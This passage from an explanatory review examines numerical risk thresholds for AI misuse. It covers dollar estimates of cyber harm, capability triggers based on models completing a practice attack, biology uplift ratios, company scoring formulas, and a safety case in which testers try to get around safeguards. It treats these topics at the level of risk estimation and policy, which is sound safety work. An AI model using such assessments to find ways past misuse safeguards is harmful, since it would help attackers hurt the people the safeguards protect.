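To get below $1 billion, safeguards would have to remove about 98.5 per cent of the exposure that public access creates. The adjustments for each form of release are guesses unsupported by measurements, so the table does not establish that vetting customers achieves this, although it seems to. Anterola and colleagues call the adjustments targets for an audit. The comparison with the law is also inexact, because the law's figure refers to damage from one incident, while theirs is a year's total from mostly small crimes.

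They have more confidence in the result for public access, which stays above $1 billion even if global damage is only $100 billion. About $18 billion would remain even if defenders' own use of AI canceled all the added harm from the most common crimes.

But a limit of $1 billion would not separate dangerous models from safer ones. By the same calculation, a model that never completes the 32-step practice attack described earlier still adds $49.9 billion, because most of the estimate comes from password theft, fraud and common malware. Claude Opus 4.6 was already on the market and never completed the attack in ten runs, yet a company that applied the limit literally would have had to withdraw it.

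### A trigger that needs no dollar estimate

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that does not depend on the dollar figures. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the whole practice attack within a fixed computing budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so both would have crossed the threshold in April 2026. OpenAI added safeguards under its own cyber threshold. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so its policy required no response to the result. The paper also outlines higher thresholds for models that find unknown software flaws by themselves and for models that break into well-defended targets.

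The trigger is easy to check, but its statistical wording adds less protection than it seems to. It applies when the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero, and any single success meets that condition. With 1 success in 10 runs, for example, the 95 per cent interval starts at about 0.25 per cent. The number of runs matters more, because a model that completes 2 per cent of its runs has an 18 per cent chance of at least one success in 10 runs and an 87 per cent chance in 100. Anterola and colleagues require companies to fix the number of runs in advance, but for a fair comparison, all companies would also have to use the same number.

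The paper's figures show that absolute estimates can vary widely with the method used. The chance of completing an attack on a large company is 0.60 based on the practice runs but 0.084 when the scores for the separate steps are multiplied. Anterola and colleagues treat these as two estimates of the same quantity and don't explain the sevenfold gap. AI may account for part of it, because the step scores come from SaferAI's ransomware baseline, which describes criminals without AI. Using 0.084 would lower the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion. That is still above a limit of $1 billion but below a limit of $60 billion, so the verdict would change only at the higher limit.

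### Why biology has no numerical threshold

Anterola and colleagues could not set even a capability trigger for biology. They looked for a test that the best models haven't already mastered, that several organisations have validated, and that covers the whole pathway. No existing test meets all three conditions.

Instead, they describe what a future threshold might look like. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and a computer would combine the estimates many times, as in the cyber models. The threshold might apply if at least a tenth of the results showed AI doubling the chance of success. Most of the increase would have to come from acquiring materials, preparing the agent or delivering it. Without that condition, a model could cross the threshold just by answering planning questions well, which leading models already do.

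A threshold stated as a ratio doesn't require estimates of attempts or casualties. It can't show that a risk is acceptable, though, because a doubling from 1 in a million and a doubling from 1 in 100 both give a ratio of 2. Small trials can also leave it unclear whether a model exceeds the threshold. Anthropic measured a ratio of 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5 in a trial with experts, just under its limit of 2. According to Anterola and colleagues, the sample was small and the company reported no confidence interval, so the true ratio could easily have been on either side of the limit.

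### Scores in company frameworks

Some companies already use scores in the documents that explain how they manage AI risks. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe how the chipmaker NVIDIA scores hazards from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

The frequency score ranges from 1 ("very low probability") to 4 ("high probability"). Each of the other factors gets a score of 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher scores for harms that last longer, start faster, or are harder to detect or predict.

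The scoring table doesn't define a "high" probability or the period it covers, so two engineers could give the same hazard different scores even if they agree on the facts. The formula also measures severity by how long a harm lasts and how suddenly it starts, but not by how many people it affects. An epidemic with a very low probability and the worst score on everything else could therefore get 16 (1 × 4 × 4), the same as a recurring nuisance with a high probability and the middle score on everything else (4 × 2 × 2).

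The worked template gives a disinformation hazard a score of 49, which no combination of values in the table can produce. The nearest possible score is 48. The template then lists three safeguards and a remaining risk of 5, without showing how much each one lowered the risk.

Simkin and colleagues say that the exact amount of any one risk is not very informative, and that they want to compare risks across models. Comparing models requires less than setting an absolute limit, but everyone still has to use the words the same way.

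Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the published frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They call NVIDIA's scoring sophisticated but find no apparent connection to any model of how harm would happen. None of the companies publishes probability or severity scores for its risk models, and none states the risk it will tolerate as a combination of the two. OpenAI, for instance, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. The assessment covers the companies' written frameworks rather than their practices, and uses a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

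### A safety case with a numerical limit

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how one could include an absolute limit. Its hypothetical developer converts verbal risk levels into a number, T, which is the most expected harm per year that the AI system is allowed to add. The paper leaves the value of T to the developer.

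The developer then estimates how long would-be attackers persist and how their chance of success grows with time. Testers try to get around the safeguards, and the developer adds the time they take to the time an attack would need. In the invented example below, half the attackers give up after 3 months and half after 12, and safeguards double the time needed to make the same progress.

| | Success within 3 months | Success within 12 months | Average |
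|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 1% | 0.5% |
| AI without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| AI with safeguards | 0.5% | 4% | 2.25% |

The protected system raises the average chance of success by 1.75 percentage points. With 10 attempts a year and $100 million in damage per success, it adds $17.5 million a year in expected harm. The developer would release it if T were $20 million but not if T were $10 million.

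One formula in the paper appears to contain a misprint. It calculates the risk without AI from the success rates for AI without safeguards. In the example, this would mean subtracting 6 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent, and the AI system would appear to make attacks less likely. The surrounding definitions make the intended meaning clear, but a developer who copied the formula as printed would get the wrong answer.

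The developer keeps testing after release and has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access if the risk is heading above T. In one simulation, someone finds a way around all the safeguards at once, and the risk takes three months to exceed T, so a month is fast enough. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow for an attack that takes only days. They describe their calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think it is usually better than having no model. The plan for responding may be its most practical feature, since a developer can strengthen safeguards when testers start getting past them faster, even if nobody knows the true number of attempts.

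### What the law asks for

A developer needs a stated limit before it can use a stepwise score to accept a risk. Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. The second draft of the Code, from December 2024, asked developers to state when they would stop development or deployment because their safeguards could not keep a risk below an unacceptable level. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, has published an example framework based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter. It separates identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether to accept them, and a stepwise score belongs in the analysis.

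California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating them. Anterola and colleagues note that the law penalises a company for breaking its own framework, not for missing a shared minimum. If a company promises to act on "high" risks without defining "high", it is therefore hard to show that it broke its promise.

### A reporting template

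A regulator or outside reviewer can check a score only if the assessor reports how they produced it. The template below lists the score for every step, the evidence for it and its uncertainty. The entries are for the extortion example without AI, and both the numbers and the evidence are invented.

| Step | Score | Plausible range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access through an employee | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Fake scam messages sent to staff at similar firms |
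| Access through a software flaw | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | Scans of similar firms' software |
| Spread | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | Authorised break-in tests |
| Disruption | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Incident reports |
| Payment | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | Expert judgement only |

The assessor also has to report how the steps fit together and what could change the result.

| Item | Entry for the extortion example |
|---|---|
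| Scenario | A criminal group without AI obtains a ransom from a mid-sized firm |
| Unit | Probability per attempt against one firm |
| Dependence between steps | Either access route is enough, and the two are assumed to be statistically independent. Each later score assumes success at every earlier step. |
| Combination rule | Union rule for access, then multiplication |
| Result | 0.044, or "very unlikely" on the British scale |
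| Result under a second rule | "Moderately likely" under the lowest-score rule |
| Most influential uncertainty | Payment, which moves the result from 0.009 to 0.079 across its range |
| Evidence that would change the score | Records of how often disrupted firms pay. If 20 in 100 did, the result would fall to about 0.018. |

To show what AI adds, an assessor should fill in a second copy with the same scenario and unit. Raising spread to 0.6, as in the earlier comparison, would give 0.066.

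The completed template also shows which decisions the score can already support. Limiting spread beats fixing the software flaw at every value in the payment range, so a firm could choose between those safeguards now. The firm couldn't yet be sure that spread is the limiting step, because payment might be as low as 0.1. The regulator with a limit of $3 million a year would have to wait for the payment records, because the estimated loss ranges from about $0.4 million to $4 million.
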